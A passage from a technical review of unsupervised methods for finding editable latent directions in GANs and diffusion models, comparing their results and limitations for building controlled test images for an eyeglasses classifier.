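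The same criterion works for curved paths. *WarpedGANSpace* (Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras, 2021) replaces each fixed vector with a smooth function over the latent space. *ContraCLIP* (2022) describes this function as a sum of positive and negative bell-shaped bumps. The function's slope gives the direction at each point, so the path can bend as the code moves. Straight lines are a special case, and Tzelepis and colleagues report that the curved paths gave stronger and less entangled changes.

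Other work gives mixed results on whether curved paths help. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) found that W is warped, so the best directions differ across the space. Over large steps, directions computed separately for each starting code stayed more stable than those of GANSpace and SeFa, and curved paths rarely collapsed. But in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019), straight paths in BigGAN gave more realistic zooms than nonlinear ones, although the straight paths zoomed less than intended. A straight direction is also easier to document, because the tester can store one vector and one name.

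### Independence instead of variance

PCA makes the coordinates uncorrelated and the directions perpendicular, but neither property guarantees that an attribute has its own direction. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (2023), Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan replace PCA in GANSpace with independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for coordinates that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. Its directions needn't be perpendicular. ICA can't separate Gaussian coordinates, so it would be useless on StyleGAN's Gaussian input codes z, but it can work on the codes in W.

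They edited 1,000 generated faces, each along one randomly chosen direction, and computed the FID between the original and edited images. For StyleGAN2 the results were:

| Method | Components | FID, α from −3 to 3 | FID, α from −6 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 500 | 25.26 | 33.33 |
| ICA | 20 | 25.48 | 35.16 |
| ICA | 100 | 20.13 | 25.43 |

This FID compares the edited faces with the same faces before editing, so an edit that did nothing would get a perfect score. Palaev and colleagues interpret the lower FID of ICA with 100 components as higher quality, but it may mean that the edits were weaker. Their evidence that ICA separates attributes better is their visual inspection of examples. On a second, smaller GAN, where they ran ICA on a feature layer, its FID was almost the same as PCA's.

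ICA also has little dependence left to remove, because Härkönen and colleagues had already found that GANSpace's coordinates in W are close to independent. Attributes that occur together in the training photographs, such as glasses and older faces, are not independent, so ICA has no particular reason to give each its own direction. Palaev and colleagues did use ICA to find directions for brightness, weight and background that PCA had not given them. The tester of the eyeglasses classifier wants a brightness direction, so ICA may be worth trying as a second pass over codes already sampled for GANSpace.

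A newer method drops the perpendicular constraint in another way. In *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, Vali and Bäckström (2024) fit a long, bent line to the sampled codes. The line consists of straight pieces joined at corner points, and each piece is a candidate direction. Training moves the corners to reduce the squared distance between the codes and the line. The user then generates the image at every corner and looks for neighboring corners whose images differ in only one respect. That difference suggests a name for the direction before anyone tries the edit.

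In a test with 20 people and seven named directions, participants preferred these directions to those of GANSpace, SeFa and LatentCLR for smile, hair color, age, baldness and race. Vali and Bäckström describe inspecting the corners as quick, which is true for large changes. They found head rotation with 4 corners and age with 64. They found smile, hair color and makeup on a line with 4,096 corners, which means inspecting many more faces.

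### Changes confined to one region

A tester may want to change one part of the picture and leave the rest alone. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs*, search for such changes with a method called ReSeFa. The user draws a rough box on one generated image, for example around the mouth. ReSeFa then computes the Jacobian, a matrix that contains the rate at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. Splitting its rows gives J_in for the pixels inside the box and J_out for the rest. A small edit of strength α changes the inside by about α²‖J_in n‖², measured as a sum of squared pixel differences, and likewise for the outside. ReSeFa maximizes the ratio

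‖J_in n‖² / ‖J_out n‖²

The solutions satisfy J_inᵀJ_in n = λJ_outᵀJ_out n, a generalized version of SeFa's eigenvector equation. The solution with the largest λ is the best direction. The ratio is undefined if a direction leaves the outside region unchanged, so Zhu and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator.

Ranking directions by this ratio can reverse their ranking by size. For example, if one direction changes the inside by 4 and the outside by 8, and another changes the inside by 1 and the outside by 0.1, the first makes the larger edit. But its ratio is 0.5, while the second's is 10. Unlike SeFa, ReSeFa also accounts for the whole generator, because the Jacobian measures how the pixels change with the code.

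Zhu and colleagues tested ReSeFa on StyleGAN2 faces with four edits: closing the eyes, closing the mouth, adding lipstick and enlarging the nose. They used a face recognition network to measure identity similarity between the original and edited faces. The similarity was 0.83 to 0.89 for ReSeFa. For single style channels, it was about 0.5 when closing the eyes or mouth and higher for the other two edits. But the style channels changed the pixels outside the edited region less in every edit except closing the mouth. ReSeFa's clearest advantage is speed. It took half a second, compared with 10 seconds for the style channels.

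ReSeFa works poorly on very small regions, such as one tooth, and on one half of a symmetric pair, such as one eye. Head pose in StyleGAN is also hard to find with it, even with a large box. Lighting affects the whole picture, so a box around part of a face doesn't suit it well. The method needs no labels, but the user has to choose where to look, so success still depends partly on suspecting the right attribute in advance.

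### Changing the generator

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Householder Projector for Unsupervised Latent Semantics Discovery*, modify the generator so that SeFa works better on it. They argue that SeFa mixes attributes because the weight matrix A stretches a few directions far more than the others, so several attributes end up in those few. Making all 512 stretch factors equal would spread the variation so thinly that no single direction had a visible effect. They therefore write A as

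A = UDVᵀ

where U and V are orthogonal matrices and D has ten ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each modified layer then has ten directions of equal strength and ignores the rest. To keep U and V orthogonal during training, they build them from Householder reflections, matrices of the form I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖², and train only the vectors h.

This changes the pictures, so Song and colleagues fine-tune the generator and discriminator for 1% of the original training steps. Fine-tuning took an hour and a half on four graphics cards for the FFHQ faces.

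They measured what share of each direction's correlations with six attributes fell on its intended attribute. The eyeglasses direction reached 88%, against 23% for SeFa on the original model, where the direction affected identity slightly more than glasses. For age, the shares were 67% and 22%. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the gain, since two older methods for separating attributes reached only 42% and 37% for glasses with the same number of extra steps. Gender remained difficult, with 52% falling on gender and another 32% on pose.

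But the mathematical argument has a gap. When ten stretch factors are equal, any ten perpendicular directions in the same ten-dimensional space satisfy SeFa's criterion equally well. The argument therefore can't explain why these particular ten should each control one attribute, and the case for the method depends on the measurements.

Image quality on FFHQ stayed about the same (FID 4.40, previously 4.48). It got worse on all three StyleGAN3 models, for example from 2.54 to 4.17 on full-body photographs. Song and colleagues attribute this to smaller training batches. A tester also has to redo any inversions, because the modified generator no longer gives the same image for the same code.

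### One style channel at a time

StyleGAN's S space allows an even simpler edit, in which the user adds α to one style value and leaves the others fixed. This is the usual edit formula with a direction that has a single nonzero entry. Chen and colleagues used controls of this kind to expose weaknesses in the eyeglasses classifiers.

Wu and colleagues explain that single channels are promising because a style value acts on one channel of one layer, whereas a number in W feeds into every style value of every layer. To measure the difference, they generated 500,000 faces and scored them with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither very rare nor nearly universal, and used only the highest-scoring 2% and lowest-scoring 2% of faces for each. They then trained models to predict each attribute from the latent code. From these models they computed the disentanglement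 scores and a completeness score, which is high if each attribute depends on only one number in the code.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Accuracy of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

W and S contain nearly the same information about the attributes, but S separates the attributes better. The exact score depends on the images. In a second comparison, with different faces and 25 attributes, S scored 0.63. S's lead over W seems to depend less on the images, since the StyleGAN3 result in *Third Time's the Charm?* held for both aligned and unaligned faces.

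These scores apply to the individual numbers in a code, but GANSpace and SeFa combine many numbers of w into each direction, so W's 0.54 is not a score for their directions. In a separate comparison, Wu and colleagues tested edits to gender, gray hair and lipstick. For the same change in the target attribute, their single-channel edits altered other attributes less than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN did. For example, GANSpace's lipstick edit also lightened the face.

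The right channel is hard to find among 9,088. Wu and colleagues used a segmentation network to check which part of the face each channel affected across 1,000 images. They found 1,871 channels that acted mainly on one region, over half of them on clothes or hair. To find a channel for a chosen attribute, they looked for style values that differed consistently between example images and the average face, which usually takes ten to thirty examples. The search therefore avoids attribute labels only if the tester inspects the channels by eye.

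Wu and colleagues found at least one dedicated channel for 16 of 26 attributes, including gray hair, but none for others such as "young" or "chubby". For lighting, the 3,040 channels that convert features to color are an obvious place to start, because changing them altered color without altering shape. Those in late layers affected the whole image.

| Method | What it optimizes | Training or sampling | Likely to miss |
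|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor | Easy guessing of direction and edit strength | Trains directions and a second network | Subtle changes that resemble others |
| LatentCLR | Similar feature changes within an edit, different ones between edits | Trains directions | Attributes whose effect varies between images |
| WarpedGANSpace | Distinguishable curved paths | Trains paths | Subtle changes that resemble others |
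| ICA | Statistical independence | Samples codes | Attributes that usually occur together |
| Space-filling line | Small distance from codes to the line | Samples codes and trains the line | Small or rare changes, unless the line has many corners |
| ReSeFa | Change inside a box relative to outside | Neither; needs derivatives for one image | Pose, lighting and tiny regions |
| Householder projector | Ten equally strong directions per modified layer | Fine-tunes the generator | Anything beyond those ten |
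| Style channels | Nothing; every channel is a candidate | Samples images to rank channels | Attributes spread over several channels |

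## Can directions be found in diffusion models?

Several methods find directions in diffusion models, some without labels. These directions are harder to use than a GAN's because a diffusion model builds each image over many steps and has no single short code to change. A tester has to specify which part of the network a direction acts on and during which steps. Many directions also apply to only one image.

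### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model is a network that removes noise from pictures. Training mixes each clean image x₀ with random Gaussian noise ε in varying proportions:

xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) ε

The step t runs from 0, the clean image, to T (often 1,000), where the image is almost pure noise. As t increases, aₜ falls from 1 to nearly 0. (Papers usually write aₜ with α, but here α stands for edit strength.) The network receives xₜ and t and learns to predict ε.

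To generate a picture, the user starts from pure noise and works back from step T to step 0. DDIM, a widely used procedure without randomness, splits each step into two parts. It first uses the network's prediction εₜ to estimate the clean image:

Pₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) εₜ) / √aₜ

It then adds back slightly less noise than before:

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ Pₜ + Dₜ, where Dₜ = √(1 − aₜ₋₁) εₜ

The early denoising steps determine the overall content, and the later ones add fine detail. Because DDIM involves no randomness, the user can run it in reverse to turn a real photograph into noise that reproduces it almost exactly, much more accurately than GAN inversion does.

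The starting noise is the closest thing to a latent code, but *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) points out that it has as many dimensions as the image. For a 256 by 256 color image, that is 196,608 numbers, compared with 512 in a StyleGAN code. Shifting the noise along a direction tends to distort the image or change the wrong thing. Some models, including Stable Diffusion, denoise a smaller, compressed image and then decode it. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) gives an example with 64 by 64 cells of four numbers each, which is still 16,384 numbers. The paper also considers the network's inner layers and the encoded text prompt, and concludes that it is unclear which of these should count as the latent space.

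### h-space and the asymmetric reverse process

The most popular place to look for directions is h-space, which Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) proposed in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*. The network that predicts the noise is often a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the picture to a coarse grid of features, and its second half expands the grid back to full size. H-space consists of the activations at the middle layer, where the grid is coarsest. Each denoising step has its own activations, hₜ. They don't contain everything about the picture, because a U-Net also has shortcuts that carry finer features around the middle.

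Adding a shift Δε directly to the predicted noise has almost no effect, because the resulting changes in Pₜ and Dₜ nearly cancel in xₜ₋₁. For example, if a rises from 0.50 to 0.51 in one step, the first term of xₜ₋₁ changes by −0.714Δε and the second by +0.700Δε, which leaves only −0.014Δε. Kwon and colleagues prove that this remainder is negligible for a single small step. The remainders could still add up over hundreds of steps, but in their example images the final picture hardly changes.

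Their solution is the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp, which shifts the activations for Pₜ and leaves Dₜ alone:

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ Pₜ(hₜ + Δhₜ) + Dₜ(hₜ)

The two changes no longer cancel. Asyrp applies the shift only during the early steps, while the model is still settling the content.

Kwon and colleagues found that these shifts behave much like directions in a GAN. The same Δh has the same effect on different faces, and scaling it changes the strength of the edit. A negative multiple reverses the edit, although training covered only the positive direction. Averaging the shifts over 20 images gave almost identical results, and so did averaging over both the images and the editing steps. The second average is a single fixed vector, the nearest equivalent to n in the GAN edit formula.

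Asyrp requires supervision, because the user describes each attribute in words. CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common space, supplies the training signal. To add a smile, Asyrp trains a small network to produce shifts that move the image in CLIP's space in the direction from "face" to "smiling face". A second loss term penalizes large changes to the picture. Training takes about 20 minutes per attribute on three graphics cards.

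In one study, 80 participants compared edits made by Asyrp with those made by DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. They preferred Asyrp overall in 95% of comparisons on ordinary face edits and 63% on edits unlike anything in the training photographs, such as turning a face into a Pixar character. The participants judged quality and how natural the change looked, so the study doesn't show how much other attributes changed.

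Kwon and colleagues say that Asyrp seldom changes an image's overall style or the objects outside its main subject. This is a drawback for testers, because the attributes that shouldn't affect a classifier are often in the background.

### Principal components and Jacobians

Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, apply GANSpace's idea to h-space. They run PCA on the activations from many images and use the principal components as directions, which requires no labels or text. The same directions apply to every image. The directions were less interpretable for models of churches and bedrooms than for models of faces.

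Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, look for changes to the noisy image xₜ that have the largest effect on h-space. At a chosen step, they consider the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each number in h changes with each number in xₜ. A small change v to the noisy image changes h by about Jv, so they

maximize ‖Jv‖² over all v of length 1

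This is SeFa's problem with J in place of the weight matrix A. The solutions are the right singular vectors of J, which are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ. J has 196,608 columns for a 256 by 256 image, so Park and colleagues approximate its leading singular vectors without computing the full matrix. They use the power method, which repeatedly applies J and its transpose to a set of trial vectors. The user then picks a direction v and edits xₜ only at that step. Adding v directly sometimes leaves noise in the picture, so Park and colleagues instead add a multiple of the difference between the network's predictions for xₜ + v and for xₜ.

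As a check, they edited images along random directions, which badly distorted the images. When they projected the random directions onto the space spanned by the leading singular vectors before editing, the edits changed pose and other recognizable features without distortion.

The step at which a user makes an edit determines what kind of attribute the edit can change. Edits at step T changed age or species, while edits at 0.6T changed details such as facial expression or the color of an animal's nose.

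SeFa's directions work for every image because A is a fixed matrix. J, however, depends on the noisy image, the step and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt, so a direction that curls one person's hair may not curl another's. To transfer the direction v to a second image, Park and colleagues use a method they call parallel transport. They convert v to the corresponding change in h-space, project that change onto the second image's leading h-space directions, and convert the result back.

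Transferring directions between images gave consistent edits at step T but worked less well at 0.6T. This appears to be because different images' leading directions grow apart as denoising proceeds, which Park and colleagues measured by comparing pairs among 15 samples. Directions for fine attributes are therefore harder to reuse than those for coarse ones. A tester who wants to vary the smile in a thousand faces may have to find and check the smile direction separately for many of them.

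The transfer also takes time because it needs the second image's own directions. Finding 50 directions took three to four minutes on one graphics card, so a thousand faces would take 50 to 67 hours. Finding only the top three took 10 seconds, but then the attribute has to be among them.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), averages similar h-space directions from many images into one global direction, which is more convenient for a test series. However, the average can fall outside the leading directions of a particular image, and averaging makes little sense at steps where the directions differ greatly between images.

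These directions can also be entangled. On the face model, a beard edit turned a woman into a man, which Park and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of bearded women in the training data. In Stable Diffusion, some edits changed the picture abruptly instead of gradually, and edits at step T were drastic and unpredictable.

Haas and colleagues find image-specific directions with a different Jacobian, the derivative of the predicted noise with respect to h. Its singular vectors give the changes in h-space that most affect the network's output. They can also restrict the calculation to a region such as the mouth, much as ReSeFa does in a GAN. LOCO Edit (2024) also uses singular vectors of a Jacobian to make local edits. It edits the noisy image and needs only one picture to find a direction.

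### Learning directions from unlabeled pictures

NoiseCLR, by Dalva and Yanardag (2024), adapts LatentCLR's contrastive learning to diffusion models. According to *ELROND* (2026), NoiseCLR trains directions that the user adds at intermediate denoising steps. Training requires only about 100 images and no attribute labels.

*ELROND* generates many images from a prompt for a broad concept. It measures how the vector for one word of the prompt would have to change to account for the differences between these images. It then separates these changes into directions, using PCA or a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned parts. The user has to name the subject but not the attributes. For the eyeglasses classifier, a tester could use the prompt "a person wearing glasses" and check whether one of the directions changes the lighting.

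As with GANSpace and SeFa, a person still has to name the directions. *SCALEX* (2025) notes that this makes the PCA and Jacobian methods hard to use for large-scale analysis.

### Directions from the attention weights

In *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing*, Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025) calculate directions for diffusion models from the network's weights, so they need no images. This is roughly what SeFa does for GANs.

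Self-attention layers let each cell of a feature grid gather information from the others. The layer multiplies each cell's feature vector by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query, a key and a value. How well one cell's query matches another cell's key determines how much of the other cell's value it receives. Anand and colleagues look for the direction n that, when added to the features, changes the layer's output most. After several approximations, they arrive at the eigenvectors of

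C = W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VᵀW_V

This equals SeFa's AᵀA when A is the three matrices stacked vertically. The edit adds αn to the features between steps 0.8T and 0.5T. They argue that the features in that range are still noisy enough to be roughly uncorrelated and equally spread in all directions.

The derivation is much less secure than SeFa's. It assumes that SᵀS is close to the identity matrix, where S contains the attention weights. These weights are never negative and each row sums to 1, so the assumption holds exactly only if each cell attends to a single cell and no two attend to the same one, but attention ordinarily blends information from many cells. The paper also writes feature vectors as rows, which would give WWᵀ instead of WᵀW for each matrix. These products usually have different eigenvectors, so anyone reimplementing the method should check which one the code uses.

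The case for the method therefore depends on its results. Anand and colleagues compared five methods on CelebA-HQ faces, with 15 edits on each of 100 images:

| Method | Identity similarity | Directional CLIP score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention weights | 0.82 | 0.75 | 3 seconds |
| Park and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.65 | 80 seconds |
| Asyrp | 0.75 | 0.62 | 475 seconds |
| LOCO Edit | 0.70 | 0.60 | 79 seconds |
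| NoiseCLR | 0.68 | 0.58 | 1 day |

Identity similarity comes from a face recognition network. The directional CLIP score measures whether the picture changed in the direction that a text description of the edit would predict. Higher is better for both.

The self-attention method scores best on both measures, but weaker edits could explain some of its lead. A faint edit preserves identity better, and directional CLIP scores normally compare the direction of the change but not its size. Neither score measures how much other attributes changed, which a tester most needs to know.

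The times are also hard to compare because they include different kinds of work. The day listed for NoiseCLR must include training, which a user does once for many edits. Park and colleagues report 11 seconds for a complete edit with one direction and 50 denoising steps, far below the 80 seconds in this comparison. Anand and colleagues report a 60% reduction in time, although the listed times imply 96% compared with the next fastest method. Their method is clearly fast, but the exact advantage depends on the settings.

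### Directions from text prompts

Konate, Hamidi and colleagues, in *SphereEdit*, get directions from text without any training. At each step, they run the network once with a description such as "glasses" and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two noise predictions, scaled to length 1, is the direction for that attribute:

vₜ = εₜ(with "glasses") − εₜ(with empty prompt)

SphereEdit adds a direction to the model's prediction at each step. The direction depends on the current picture, so it has to be recomputed at every step for every image. An attention map, which shows where the network responds to the word for the attribute, limits the edit to the relevant region. When two attributes overlap, SphereEdit removes the shared part from one of their directions.

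Users can mix three attributes with the weights cos θ, sin θ cos φ and sin θ sin φ, whose squares add up to 1. The paper sets both angles to 90 degrees, which gives weights of 0, 0 and 1 under its formula, although it describes this setting as activating all three attributes. Equal weights require a θ of about 55 degrees and a φ of 45 degrees.

Konate and colleagues compared SphereEdit with four other text-based editors on 100 FFHQ faces. When adding glasses and a mustache, it scored 0.757 for similarity to the original person, measured with CLIP, and the next best method scored 0.740. On structural similarity, the scores were 0.703 and 0.627. An edit with three attributes took about 12 seconds. The comparison included no unsupervised methods, so it doesn't test whether text gives cleaner directions than PCA or a Jacobian.

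Text prompts share the drawback of labels, since they only reach attributes that the tester has already thought of.

| Method | Text the user must supply | Where the edit acts |
|---|---|---|
| Asyrp | Description of the attribute | h-space, early steps |
| PCA in h-space | None | h-space |
| Park and colleagues | None; a prompt is optional | Noisy image, one step |
| LOCO Edit | None | Noisy image |
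| NoiseCLR | None | Intermediate denoising steps |
| *ELROND* | Prompt for the subject | One word of the prompt |
| Self-attention weights | None | Input of an attention layer, 0.8T to 0.5T |
| SphereEdit | Description of each attribute | Predicted noise |

### Borrowing directions from StyleGAN

*GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) teaches a diffusion model to reproduce the effects of single style channels from StyleGAN2's S space, which already separate attributes well, instead of searching the diffusion model for directions. An unsupervised method groups the channels by what they change, and a vision-language model or a person then keeps the meaningful groups.

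For training, Sun and colleagues invert a real photograph into StyleGAN and generate two pictures, a plain reconstruction and an edited version that differs in one channel. They add identical noise to both pictures and to the photograph, and record the h-space activations of all three. The change from the reconstruction to the edited version captures only the edit, whereas comparing the photograph with the edited version would also include StyleGAN's reconstruction errors. They transfer this change to the photograph's activations and train a single network, the Navigator, to predict it for all the channels. The network's inputs are the channel, the edit strength, the diffusion step and the photograph's activations.

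They also keep the length of h constant by moving it along the surface of a sphere. Asyrp adds its shift in a straight line, which can make h longer. For example, if the shift is perpendicular to h and half as long, h becomes 12% longer. The U-Net's shortcut features then no longer match h, which causes visible flaws.

On FFHQ, GeoNaviDiff had an FID of 26.8, compared with 53.9 for Asyrp and 75.7 for edits made in StyleGAN itself after inversion. Its score for unintended changes elsewhere in the picture was 0.08, lower than Asyrp's 0.18 and StyleGAN's 0.30. Its disentanglement score was 0.76, close to the 0.75 that Wu and colleagues found for S, although the two tests covered different attributes. GeoNaviDiff also had the best scores on animal faces and cars.

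This provides named directions that work across images, which are hard to get from the Jacobian methods. But it can only transfer changes that a StyleGAN for the same kind of picture already makes, so testers who turned to diffusion because no suitable GAN existed can't use it.

### When the extra trouble is worthwhile

The main reason to use a diffusion model is that it can handle more kinds of images. Stable Diffusion, for example, covers far more subjects than a GAN trained only on faces or cars. Accurate inversion also helps, because a tester can start from real photographs that people have already labeled correctly. For the eyeglasses classifier, the tester can relight the original test photographs with little risk that inversion itself removes the glasses.

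Diffusion models are slower than StyleGAN because they commonly need 50 or more passes to make an image, while StyleGAN needs one. A lighting series with 11 edit strengths for each of 1,000 faces contains 11,000 images. Generating them on one graphics card takes about 9 hours at 3 seconds each, the fastest time in Anand and colleagues' comparison, and about 34 hours at 11 seconds each. The gap may be narrowing. Adhikarla (2026), in *RemEdit*, reports real-time editing that builds on h-space, with 50% pruning, which leaves out part of the network's computation.

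Repeatability is a bigger problem than speed. Testing a face classifier under different lighting requires one direction that changes the lighting in the same way on every face, and the published evidence for such directions in diffusion models is mostly example images or scores for identity and overall quality. Some editing methods, including those of Kwon and colleagues and Park and colleagues, also add fresh random noise in the final steps to sharpen the picture. The tester should use the same random seed for the original and edited pictures, because otherwise random details could change the classifier's answer.

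Many recent text-to-image models use transformers instead of a U-Net, so they have no h-space in this sense. Park and colleagues leave open whether such models have a feature space with the same useful properties, and Anand and colleagues leave extending their work to transformers for future research.

A tester should therefore start with a GAN for faces, cars and other subjects for which a good StyleGAN exists. A diffusion model makes more sense for subjects that no GAN covers well, or when the test has to use real photographs. In those cases, PCA in h-space and the self-attention method are the most practical unsupervised options to try first, because both give directions that a tester can apply to every image.

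## Do the directions match concepts that people recognize?

Many directions match a recognizable concept, but few change only that concept. Others can change the picture visibly without anyone being able to name the change. To vary the lighting in a series of test images, a tester needs a direction that has a visible effect, that people agree is about lighting, and that leaves everything else alone. Visible effects are common and effects that people can name are fairly common, but there is much less evidence that directions change only the named attribute.

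### Can people see and name the change?

Shen and Zhou asked 10 annotators to judge SeFa's directions on five image collections. For each collection they generated 2,000 images and edited them along the top 50 directions from the generator's bottom, middle and top layers. They report two counts for each group of 50:

| Collection | Bottom layers (0–1) | Middle layers (2–5) | Top layers (6 and up) |
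|---|---|---|---|
| Anime faces | 12/12 | 26/26 | 38/50 |
| Cats | 14/15 | 21/28 | 47/50 |
| Cars | 10/10 | 16/22 | 22/34 |
| Churches | 15/15 | 18/26 | 48/50 |
| Streetscapes | 9/9 | 12/18 | 15/36 |

According to the caption, the first number counts directions with an obvious effect and the second counts semantically meaningful ones. But in the top layers of the car model, that would make 34 directions meaningful when only 22 had an obvious effect, and annotators could hardly find meaning in a change they couldn't see. The numbers make more sense the other way round, with 34 obvious changes, 22 of them meaningful.

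On that reading, 401 of the 750 directions (53%) had an obvious effect and 323 (43%) were meaningful. If the caption is right, the two percentages swap. Either way, people found about half of SeFa's top 50 directions meaningful.

In the bottom layers, only 9 to 15 of the 50 directions changed the image in an obvious way, but annotators could interpret nearly all of those. In the top layers, many more directions have visible effects, and more of them are hard to interpret, especially for cars and streetscapes. A tester looking for directions that change lighting would search the top layers and can expect to discard some that clearly change the image but are hard to interpret.

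The annotators judged whether a direction was meaningful, so two of them could have had different meanings in mind. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, tested agreement more directly by asking crowdworkers to describe each change in their own words. They used a BigGAN trained on scenes such as kitchens and lakes, took 600 directions from each of three sources, and collected ten descriptions of every direction:

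| Source of directions | Distinct words used | Agreement in wording (BLEU) | Agreement in meaning (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,316 | 8.86 | 0.375 |
| GANSpace | 2,975 | 8.24 | 0.343 |
| Layer-selective | 3,156 | 7.17 | 0.393 |

Layer-selective directions are random directions that Schwettmann and colleagues adjusted to change the features at one chosen layer as little as possible. People agreed less about GANSpace's directions than about random ones on both measures. But the test was a hard one for GANSpace, because it went well beyond the top 20 components and applied the same edit strength to every component, although they work best over very different ranges. People also used a smaller vocabulary to describe the random directions, which makes some overlap between descriptions more likely.

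Schwettmann and colleagues then used 5,120 descriptions of layer-selective directions to build a direction for each common word. They assumed that a direction described as "tall red building" is roughly the sum of the directions for "tall", "red" and "building", and solved for the word directions by regression. New participants saw an original image and four edited versions, and picked the one that matched a given word. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

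Among the most frequent words, accuracy averaged 79% for attributes such as color, 64% for objects and 47% for geometry. Participants recognized "darker" in 93% of trials for kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets, but "brighter" in only 73%, 47% and 53%, respectively. When the researchers built a direction from one kind of scene and applied it to another, overall accuracy fell to 39%. They point out that the same word can require different changes, since a kitchen may get brighter through extra lamps and a cottage through stronger sun.

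These word directions depend on human descriptions, so they are no longer unsupervised. The test shows only that people could spot the named change among four pictures, and other things in the picture may have changed as well.

### Naming by vision-language models

Looking through hundreds of directions takes a long time, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can do some of the work. *Explaining latent representations of generative models with large multimodal models* (2024) tried this with GPT-4-vision and three other models. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *LatentExplainer*, developed the idea into a procedure with a way to decline:

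1. Make two rows of images that show the same edit from different starting conditions.
2. Give them to the model with a hint that both rows share one pattern of change, and ask for a one-sentence description or the answer "No clear explanation".
3. Repeat the question several times and compute the average similarity between the answers.
4. If the average is below about 0.26, record that the direction has no clear explanation. Otherwise keep the answer that is most similar to the rest.

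Three human annotators described the same images. On a diffusion model for faces, GPT-4o alone scored 3.5 out of 100 for overlap with their wording, and the full procedure raised this to 35.3. Most of the gain came from telling the model to look for what the rows had in common. The score was 4.2 without that hint and 27.4 without the repeated questions.

Zhu and colleagues chose the 0.26 threshold using the same datasets on which they report results, so it may work less well on new ones. Current models are much stronger than the 2024 models they tested and would probably score higher. Sun and colleagues' GeoNaviDiff, from October 2026, already includes a vision-language model as one option for selecting meaningful groups of style channels.

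A model's name for a direction may be incomplete even when it matches the annotators' wording. If an edit brightens a face and slightly ages it, both descriptions might mention only the brightening. A tester can use the model to draw up a shortlist, but still has to measure what else each edit changes.

### Medical images need expert names

Recognizing a change in a CT scan takes training, whereas almost anyone can tell when a face starts to smile. In *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) trained two generators on 246,016 chest CT slices from 1,010 patients: a GAN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress images into short codes and reconstruct them. They then searched both for directions using Voynov and Babenko's reconstructor method.

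The same eight changes appeared in every version of the experiment: width, height, size, rotation, vertical position, thickness, breast size and the slice's position along the body. These are properties of the body or the scan, and none is a sign of disease. For the GAN with 100 directions, the reconstructor identified the correct direction 93% of the time, so a network could distinguish almost all of them, even though the researchers consistently named only eight.

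The first author, who had no formal training in reading medical images, named the directions. Schön and colleagues acknowledge that a more experienced evaluator might have found more interesting directions. We therefore can't tell from their result whether the generators lacked a direction for something like a lung nodule or the evaluator didn't recognize it. They also note that checking a long list of directions becomes expensive when the evaluators have to be radiologists.

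Even when every image looks real, it can take an expert to tell whether a path through the latent space matches a real process. *Modelling the Ki67 Index in Synthetic HE-Stained Images Using Conditional StyleGAN Model* describes a StyleGAN that Daroach and colleagues built to generate images of prostate tissue. Pathologists judged its images nearly indistinguishable from real samples. Daroach and colleagues followed the shortest path through the latent space between images with different tissue labels. The images along the way were realistic, but their sequence didn't match how tissue changes naturally. Someone unfamiliar with those changes could easily have named the path "disease progression".

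Similar caution applies to generators that use a classifier to find attributes. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* reviews work by Lang and colleagues (2024), who used such a generator, StylEx, on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and outer eye. StylEx shows visual features that correlate with a patient's condition or demographic group, but it can't establish what causes them. The review therefore calls for experts from several disciplines to interpret the results.

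### Does only the named attribute change?

Shen and Zhou tested this by re-scoring 2,000 images from a PGGAN trained on celebrity faces, before and after moving them along each direction. They compared SeFa with the supervised InterFaceGAN. The changes in four attribute scores were:

| Direction listed for | Method | Pose | Gender | Age | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | InterFaceGAN | 0.53 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
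| Pose | SeFa | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gender | InterFaceGAN | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gender | SeFa | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Age | InterFaceGAN | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Age | SeFa | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Glasses | InterFaceGAN | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Glasses | SeFa | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

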